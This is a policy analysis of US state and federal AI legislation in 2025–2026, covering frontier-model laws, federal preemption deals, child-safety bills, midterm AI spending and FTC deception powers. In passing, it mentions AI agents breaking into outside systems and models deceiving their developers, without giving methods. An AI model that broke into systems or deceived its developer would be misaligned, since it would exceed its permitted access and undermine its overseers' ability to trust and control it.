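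On frontier models, Newsom signed two bills about auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence. SB 813, by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, sets up organizations that can assess AI systems, but the framework is voluntary, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney defended the bill in terms of direct risk, citing "real threats to humanity". In the same week, California made audits compulsory for companion chatbots, so OpenAI will have to let an outsider check how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Audits for catastrophic risk are optional, so the state does not require OpenAI to let an outsider check whether its models could help with a biological weapon.

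It is hard to tell how well SB 53 has worked in its first year. The state's emergency services office accepts incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first anonymized summary and the attorney general's first one on whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. No enforcement case is publicly known.

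The companies probably did not have to report the summer's break-ins by AI agents to California, since they disclosed no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, unless a model had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. The late amendments made a practical difference, because the July 2025 version would have counted a loss of control that damaged property.

### Alone or together

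| Law or bill | Subject | Strongest frontier provision | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Frontier models | Ban on dangerous releases, about 5 of 5 | Vetoed, counts as passed by one chamber |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Whistleblower protection, 3 of 5 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Incident reporting, 2 of 5 | Enacted |
| Illinois act | Frontier models | Audit, 4 of 5 | Enacted |
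| Utah HB 286 | Frontier models and children | Whistleblower protection, 3 of 5 | Approved in committee |
| California SB 1119 | Children | None | Enacted |

So far, every state that has enacted frontier-model duties has done so in a bill openly about catastrophic risk. Bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that combined chatbot and frontier-model rules either failed or lost their frontier chapters. This is weak evidence against combining the subjects, however, because California, New York and Illinois have Democratic legislatures and governors, and the White House intervened in the Republican states. Nobody has tried a combined bill in a state like California.

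A more specific reason to think separation helped is that a governor has to sign or veto a policy bill as a whole. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before he vetoed AB 1064. If legislators had combined the two, his objection to the chatbot ban could have led him to veto the whistleblower protection and safety plans as well. The drawback of separation is that Congress can more easily override the frontier laws while leaving the children's laws in place, as several federal proposals would do.

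The two bills also changed in different ways before the governor signed them. SB 53 passed after its backers gave up the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on dangerous releases. The children's bill came back after its veto with a more workable standard and with audits added. In California, concern for children evidently made strict duties easier to pass than concern about catastrophe did, although those duties cover only harm to children. They might still help frontier regulation indirectly. If compulsory chatbot audits enlarge the auditing industry, a shortage of auditors will be a weaker reason to delay audits of frontier developers, though the two kinds of audit need different tests.

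## Federal offers to trade child protection for preemption of state laws

After losing a 99–1 vote in July 2025, supporters of preemption mostly stopped asking to override state child-protection laws. They either exempted those laws or offered new federal protections for children in exchange. How much each proposal would weaken frontier regulation depends on its other terms. The White House offered federal online safety laws in exchange for a block on state AI rules, with no reported duties for frontier developers. A bipartisan House bill would replace the states' frontier laws with federal duties that are stronger in most respects.

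### The executive order of December 2025

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The White House was preparing an executive order with the same aim. A letter opposing both efforts, published by the Office of Representative Matsui (2025), defended state AI laws and praised Utah's rules on mental health chatbots and California's SB 53 in the same passage.

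Trump signed the order on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this one relied on lawsuits, money and a request to Congress.

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose job was to sue states. The order suggested arguing that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to the part of their federal broadband money not needed for building networks. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
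- Two of the president's advisers were to draft a bill that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's policy.

The order also instructed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI rules.

The exception for children applied only to the proposed bill. The advisers were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The task force and the funding conditions had no such exception, so nothing in the text protected a state with a strict chatbot law from a lawsuit or a loss of funds before any bill passed.

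The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with power Congress has given it. The administration evidently saw that its position was weak, since it asked for a bill at the same time.

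### The White House offer of June 2026

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*. In return, Congress would pass three measures on online safety:

- the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors
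- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness
- a federal requirement for age verification.

Marsha Blackburn was leading the work on the text, and the offer was close to the terms she had named when she defeated the moratorium. It left out the privacy framework she had wanted but added protection for musicians and other artists, whom she had also supported.

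The package offered something to both parents and artists, who had been two of the most effective groups in the 2025 coalition. None of the three measures deals with catastrophic risk. If Congress had accepted the package as Stan describes it, California could no longer have required safety plans from developers, and no comparable federal requirement would have replaced them.

Free speech groups also objected to the trade. Some civil libertarians have long opposed age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act, arguing that such laws make adults identify themselves and push platforms to remove lawful material. When the White House attached preemption to these bills, it inherited their opponents as well. Congress had not passed the package by early December.

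That summer the House also passed its own child safety package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. Brett Guthrie, who had written the original ten-year ban on state AI laws, brought it to the floor. GovInfo's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* records that he moved to pass it under suspension of the rules, a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority and is normally used for bills with wide support. The bill's first title uses "technology verification measures" to shield minors from obscene material.

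The KIDS Act weakened the case for the White House trade. If child protection can win two-thirds of the House on its own, its supporters have less reason to give up state AI laws to get it. But the Senate had its own version of these ideas and had not agreed to the House's, so the administration still had something to offer senators who wanted a law.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

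Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different trade. On June 4 they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate model development specifically, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

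The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the draft bill. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

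Later in June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to reject the draft because of its three-year preemption, in a letter covered in StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. The sponsors do not seem to have answered the letter directly, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) had already responded to the general complaint in a Q&A. Under the draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive the non-public information developers gave the federal government, and could enforce the federal rules alongside the US attorney general. The office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and to COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, and said it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

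Letting state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal standard is a good answer to the worry that a future administration might not enforce the law. It does not address the legislators' own position, because a state legislature that thought the standard too weak could not raise it.

The sponsors conceded more when they rewrote the bill. They separated the frontier provisions from the rest of the draft and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new version preempted state law on only three subjects related to catastrophic risk, rather than on model development in general.

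### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, uses the common compute threshold of 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by size, measured by their revenue and spending totals for the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, report critical safety incidents |
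| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The spending test improves on SB 53, which applies its heavier duties only to developers with high revenue. A lab can spend billions on training long before it earns much, and the FRONTIER Act would cover it once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

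Under the bill, an independent firm audits each large developer yearly to check whether it has followed its own safety plan. For very large developers, a licensed verification organization also assesses whether the plan and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. A company that follows a poor plan could pass the audit but should fail this assessment.

Safeguards are "good enough" if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient on developers, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases can justify more risk than one selling an office assistant. The assessor would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

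Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count even when nobody is hurt, which closes the gap in SB 53. The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether all of the summer's break-ins by AI agents would have qualified, but the companies would have found it harder to argue that none did.

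The strongest provision lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison. The bill scores 5 on the five-step ranking, the same as the blocking power in the Senate talks, but only the bill has a published text.

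Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill's lack of whistleblower protection and its preemption of state safeguards. Much of the law's effect would also depend on officials who may not want to use it. The new under secretary for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Assessments of very large developers would begin only a year after the under secretary licenses the first organization able to do them, so slow licensing would delay the requirement.

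### Section 9(b) and its exceptions

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. In a public summary, the sponsors named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

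Section 9(c) lists the powers states keep. They may enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate those who use or deploy AI, and set rules for their own purchases. They may also pass laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors from harms arising from" AI. The examples are sexually explicit content, content promoting self-harm, exploitation, age verification and parental controls.

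California could argue that the word "new" excludes duties in force since January 2026. The ban on "enforcing" such laws and the sponsors' summary both suggest otherwise, and a court would probably agree with the sponsors, but the bill could easily be clearer.

The sponsors narrowed the June draft's preemption in the July bill, but they also removed its three-year limit. The July bill is clearly a better deal for a state that only wants to regulate chatbots, but less clearly so for California, which could have tried again to regulate AI after three years under the draft.

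The bill's timing could also leave a gap, because the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety plan. In the meantime, a developer could have no legal duty to follow any plan, though most of the large companies would probably keep their existing ones.

### A combined state law under Section 9(b)

Suppose a state passes a law like Utah's failed HB 286, with one plan for protecting children and another for preventing catastrophes, and Congress then enacts the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A court would ask whether each duty in the state's law requires developers to do something on a preempted subject and, if so, whether an exception applies.

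| State duty | On a preempted subject? | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a catastrophic-risk plan | Yes, disclosure | None | Blocked |
| Publish catastrophic-risk assessments before release | Yes, disclosure | None | Blocked |
| Report stolen weights or loss of control | Yes, incident reporting | None | Blocked |
| Publish a child protection plan | Probably not | Minors | Survives |
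| Publish child safety assessments before release | Probably not | Minors | Survives |
| Report that a chatbot injured a child | Probably yes, incident reporting | Minors | Survives |
| Do not punish whistleblowers | Probably not | None needed | Probably survives |

The bill does not preempt the child protection plan, for two reasons. It preempts disclosure rules only where they concern catastrophic risks, which it defines much as HB 286 did, and a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself falls outside that definition. The bill also has an exception for minors, which would protect the plan even if the definition covered such a case.

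The exception for minors matters more for incident reports. The bill's description of that subject begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit the incidents to catastrophes. Without the exception, a developer could argue that Congress had also stopped the state from asking about injured children.

The state would probably keep its whistleblower protection as well, because Section 9(b) covers what a developer discloses or reports, while a ban on retaliation concerns what its employees disclose. SB 53's protection could survive for the same reason, even though the federal bill's sponsors named that law as a target. This would be useful because the federal bill has no whistleblower protection of its own.

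The entire child protection half is therefore exempt from preemption, including the duty to assess a model before release. The exception for states that regulate deployers is narrower because it doesn't let them impose duties on developers about how they build, test or release a model. The exception for minors has no such limit, so a state could require extensive testing before release if the tests were about harm to children.

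An attempt to include catastrophic risk in such a law would probably fail, even though advocates could reasonably argue that a pandemic would kill children too. Testing whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons does not "specifically" relate to minors, and courts tend to read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, which here are all about how children use AI products.

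If Congress passed the whole bill, losing the state rules on catastrophic risk would matter less, because a federal plan, a federal audit and the emergency power would replace them. The White House's June package includes no replacement. Grouping the two proposals together as "preemption with an exception for children" is therefore misleading.

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Other AI bills were also moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. In the terms used for the other cases, the act's reach is "introduced, blocking power". Like the Senate proposal, it will have to be reintroduced in January unless Congress passes it first.

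### Will child safety groups still defend frontier laws?

In 2025, defenders of frontier AI laws benefited because preemption threatened other groups' state laws too. A bill that exempts child safety laws removes that threat for child safety groups. With limited money and staff, those groups would then have good reason to work on the next chatbot bill instead of fighting preemption. They might even support preemption if it came with a federal child safety law.

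Blackburn's move from ending the moratorium to drafting the White House package is the clearest sign that trading child protection for preemption can work. However, she has several interests as a politician, and she had set her conditions for preemption in advance. The deal was workable for one senator, but parents' groups may want something else.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also changed sides. It opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, then endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the clause and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* says the change answered the group's central concern. Public Knowledge also wanted frontier safety rules, and its analysis called for binding rules before and after a model's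 release, which the bill contains. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, likewise cited both the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. These endorsements are weak evidence of how either organization would respond to an offer without the audits.

Some evidence suggests that child safety groups would stay. Common Sense Media supported SB 53, and a group of parents in Utah defended HB 286 when they could have settled for a bill only about chatbots. Common Sense Media also rejected the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, even though the compromise listed child safety laws among its exemptions.

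That last refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compromise's burden test gave child safety groups reason to fear for their own laws. The FRONTIER Act's exception has no such test. A group that rejected a doubtful exemption in 2025 might accept one without a burden test, and Congress has not yet voted on such an exemption with no frontier duties attached.

Advocates of frontier rules would be safest assuming that some of these allies will leave for a good enough offer. The advocates can still ask for something in return for preemption, as Public Knowledge did, and judge a federal bill by the duties that would replace the state ones. They can also try to make the two subjects harder to separate, but the example above suggests that a court can still divide a combined law into its parts, even if the legislature passed it as one.

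## The coalition against large technology firms and the 2026 elections

A federal bill that exempts child safety laws gives parents' groups less reason to fight over frontier AI rules, but it offers much less to people who oppose the technology companies themselves. That opposition has aligned Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and made AI companies a target in the 2026 midterm elections. It also helps explain why a conservative Republican is sponsoring one of the strictest frontier AI bills in Congress, though it has not yet produced a federal law.

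### What the allies share and where they part

All three men opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Bannon's opposition was part of a wider split in Trump's movement, which Woolf describes as a fight between technology investors, such as Marc Andreessen, and nationalists who had already clashed with them over visas for foreign workers. Sanders came to the subject through his long campaign against the political power of billionaires. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. They argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* finds the meeting unsurprising, since stopping superintelligence would mean resisting unaccountable billionaires and their friends in government.

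Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) make a similar case for the populist frame in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. They think arguments that pit humans against machines, such as the indignity of talking to an automated help line, have limited political force. In their view, Trump's order against state AI laws gave candidates a better line of attack, because it served wealthy companies at the expense of the consumers he had promised, as a populist, to defend.

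The allies share this opponent but want different things. Senator Sanders has proposed a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, neither of which has much to do with testing models for dangerous abilities. Some religious conservatives object to the aim of the technology itself. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors". But a group of Christian ministers told the White House in a May 2025 letter that they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly and did not want to slow it down.

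The allies also disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of Silicon Valley, shares their hostility to corporate power but told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data could not become an existential threat, except by putting so many people out of work that they revolted. He could support liability or limits on corporate power but has little reason to support tests for loss of control.

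Opponents of data centres mostly worry about electricity bills, water and the local environment. They can win without affecting the regulation of frontier AI models. If a county refuses a data centre, the company can look for another county, and its duties when it releases a model stay the same.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and already handles nuclear secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needed for the tests, including a model's code, training data and weights.

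The department would test models for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states or terrorists. The bill's list of dangers also includes damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, so it covers some populist concerns as well as those of AI safety groups. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

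A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model in interstate commerce, which in practice means anywhere in the country. The penalty for deploying it anyway would be at least $1 million a day. But the ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, and the bill sets no standard that a model must pass. A company could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. On the five-step ranking, the bill falls between an independent audit and a full power to block release. It is much stronger than the voluntary testing the government does now.

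The bill made little visible progress before the summer of 2026. Then AI agents broke into outside systems, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election. There is no public record of a vote in either chamber by early December, so the bill's reach is "introduced". It will expire with the current Congress in January, but both senators have seats in the next one and can reintroduce it.

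The same two senators wrote the GUARD Act, introduced a month after the testing bill. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and make chatbot providers verify their users' ages. Chatbots would have to disclose regularly that they are not human. Companies would face criminal fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | GUARD Act |
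|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Providers of chatbots, whatever the model's size |
| What triggers them | Deploying a powerful model | Offering a chatbot to the public |
| Main duty | Submit to government testing | Check ages and keep companions away from minors |
| Frontier provision | Yes, between 4 and 5 of 5 | None |

Hawley and Blumenthal, like California's legislators, put child safety and catastrophic risk in separate bills. A small company with a popular companion chatbot would fall under the GUARD Act alone, while a developer with a very large model and no chatbot would fall under the Risk Evaluation Act alone. The disadvantage is the same as in California, since Congress can pass the popular bill on children and leave the other one in committee.

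### Humans First and the letter of September 16

Humans First, an advocacy group, tries to organize both the left and the right of this alliance. Amy Kremer, a conservative activist, works there alongside Alex McCoy, its Head of Left Coalition. In an open letter, the group asked Trump for an executive order requiring safety tests before the release of the most capable models. Bannon signed the letter, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI.

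The signatories said they did not trust companies to police themselves, which is a populist argument. But Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* lists dangers from the letter, and most of them, such as attacks on infrastructure and threats to biosecurity and military operations, belong to the national security frame. The letter also compares the tests to the oversight of aviation and nuclear technology. Populists apparently saw security language as the best way to reach Trump. Even if he had agreed to issue an executive order, it would have been as easy to revoke as Biden's. Trump has relied instead on the voluntary accord with AI companies.

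The Pro-Human AI Assembly took place on September 15, 2026, and the next day 20 organizations sent a joint letter to the Senate's leaders. They included Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Design It For Us, which all work on children or families. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed for consumers, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the AI safety groups. They made three demands:

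- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine models before deployment, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules of their own.

The signatories described these as the minimum they would expect from a federal law. They mentioned further rules on children's chatbots only as one of several other measures that deserved attention. Unlike the June 2025 letter against the moratorium, this one included a direct warning to senators that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Several groups that work mainly on children therefore signed demands about frontier AI when they could have asked only for a chatbot law.

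Signing a letter is easy, however. Public Knowledge signed even though it had already endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which conflicts with the third demand because it would block most such state rules on catastrophic risk. The group may have seen the act as a good compromise and the letter as an opening position. If so, other signatories may also accept less than a floor, and they may not all accept the same compromise.

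### The rival committees

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

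AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The biggest fight was over the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
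| South Carolina, Senate | A Leading the Future committee and a group that promotes data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
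| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future set out to punish Bores for writing a frontier AI law, and he lost. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so the industry's spending did not produce a friendlier candidate. Other state legislators may still have concluded that sponsoring such a law could bring millions of dollars of attack advertising against them.

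After June, the committees became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, mocked her industry-backed opponent as "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including Public First's own candidate in Florida, so Public First overstated its success when it called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The networks' overall success rates would also be a poor guide, because such committees improve their records by giving small amounts to candidates who are certain to win, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*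 (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of them. However, about two-thirds of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the count is fairly weak evidence about AI.

### AI and the general swing

Democrats would probably have won in 2026 without AI as an issue. Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) describes gains among much of the party's traditional coalition, as one would expect from a broad reaction against the president. CNN's polling analyst, Edwards-Levy, similarly concludes in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (2026) that Democratic voters were united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

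The swing toward Democrats can explain most of the AI industry's losses. By late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Anyone who divided their spending that way would have backed many losers in a good year for Democrats. Wealthy donors with other interests also did badly. The candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

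Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters, mostly because their questions differed. In the exit polls, where voters could call several issues major factors in their choice, more than half said this of AI data centres. In an NBC poll in October, where respondents could name only one issue as the country's most important, only 3 percent named data centres. After the election, Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

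Even the higher figure does not show that AI changed many votes. Most voters who opposed data centres supported Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who emphasized data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to distinguish themselves. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

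Local ballot measures give better evidence because voters could oppose a data centre without choosing a party. Voters sided against development on 40 of 41 measures, approving 27 that restricted or criticized data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. But the places that held these votes probably already had strong opposition, and none of the measures put a safety duty on a frontier developer.

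Voters wanted politicians to be tougher on the AI industry. When asked in Buchanan's survey which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This readiness to blame companies fits the populist frame well, but AI was not the reason most people voted as they did.

### The new majorities

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House, against 173 for the Republicans. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Hawley would be an obvious vote for his own testing bill. Overriding a veto is much harder, requiring 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

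Democrats have not decided how to handle AI. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on it, and as of October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled one out. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' powers, according to Lau and colleagues. On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not taken a position on it.

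The election may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. All three states with laws on frontier models have Democratic governors and legislatures, so such a law could now pass in more states. It is less clear whether the new governors will spend their time on frontier models. The Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They may feel they have kept their promises once they have regulated data centres.

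### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had warned AI safety advocates against this kind of politics in September 2025. His main fear in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* is that other causes will capture such a movement. He expects few people to join because of technical arguments about loss of control, so organizers have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or corporate power. Those issues have more supporters and simpler demands, and they can gradually take over. Legislators can then satisfy the movement with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

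A movement also needs stable demands, while good AI policy has to change with the technology. If campaigners had united years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, their central demand would be useless today. They also cannot easily show success, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A road safety campaign, by comparison, can count deaths and move from seatbelts to speed limits.

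Leicht also worries about credibility. Politicians listened to opponents of the moratorium partly because their anger seemed genuine. If AI safety donors pay to organize such anger, the donors' opponents can dismiss all of it as artificial, including anger that would have existed anyway. Experts who negotiate quietly with legislators would also be blamed for the movement's worst members.

Some of this has happened. Data centres became the most visible AI issue of the election. Critics attacked Utah's HB 286 by tracing its supporters' funding to effective altruism. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it was still easy to link the group to it.

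McCoy of Humans First replied that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the result. He told Transformer that if AI safety advocates do not take part in "capital-P politics", their concerns "will be left out". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the election gives his argument some support. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, took this as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen their polling. Voters were already angry, so safety advocates could not have kept AI out of populist politics by staying away.

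McCoy's argument explains why politicians will act, but not why they would choose a useful law. Mamo admitted to Mills that he did not think "we have a robust policy response set of answers yet" to workers' fears. A general demand to rein in AI companies could lead to a testing requirement, a tax, a ban on data centres or only hearings. Legislators are also unlikely to accept a remedy as drastic as a treaty to stop superintelligence unless they believe superintelligence is dangerous.

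The allies can support more modest laws for different reasons, as long as they agree on the text. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was already before Congress when AI agents started breaking into other people's systems, so its sponsors could ask for a vote without drafting a new bill. The September letter also comes close to Leicht's own alternative to a mass movement, a set of narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. Common Sense Media can speak for parents and Consumer Reports for buyers without claiming that their members joined because of extinction risk.

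## The Federal Trade Commission's power over deception

Consumer groups can turn to existing law without waiting for Congress to pass an AI bill. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it against most businesses. The commission has used it against sellers of AI products under both Biden and Trump, and in 2026 it opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a ban on deception mainly holds companies to what they have told their customers. Its value for frontier safety depends on what developers have promised and on whether the commissioners want to act.

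### Deception and unfairness

As the FTC (1983) explained in a policy statement that it sent to Congress, a deception case has three parts:

1. A claim, an omission or some other practice is likely to mislead. The commission judges the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not cure a false headline.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. If a company aims its marketing at children, for example, the commission asks how an ordinary child would understand it.
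3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The commission presumes that express claims are material, and usually claims about safety too, but the company can offer evidence against this.

Companies can still exaggerate in ways that nobody takes seriously. But a factual claim implies that the company has grounds for it, so a claim with no reasonable basis can be deceptive even if nobody has proved it false.

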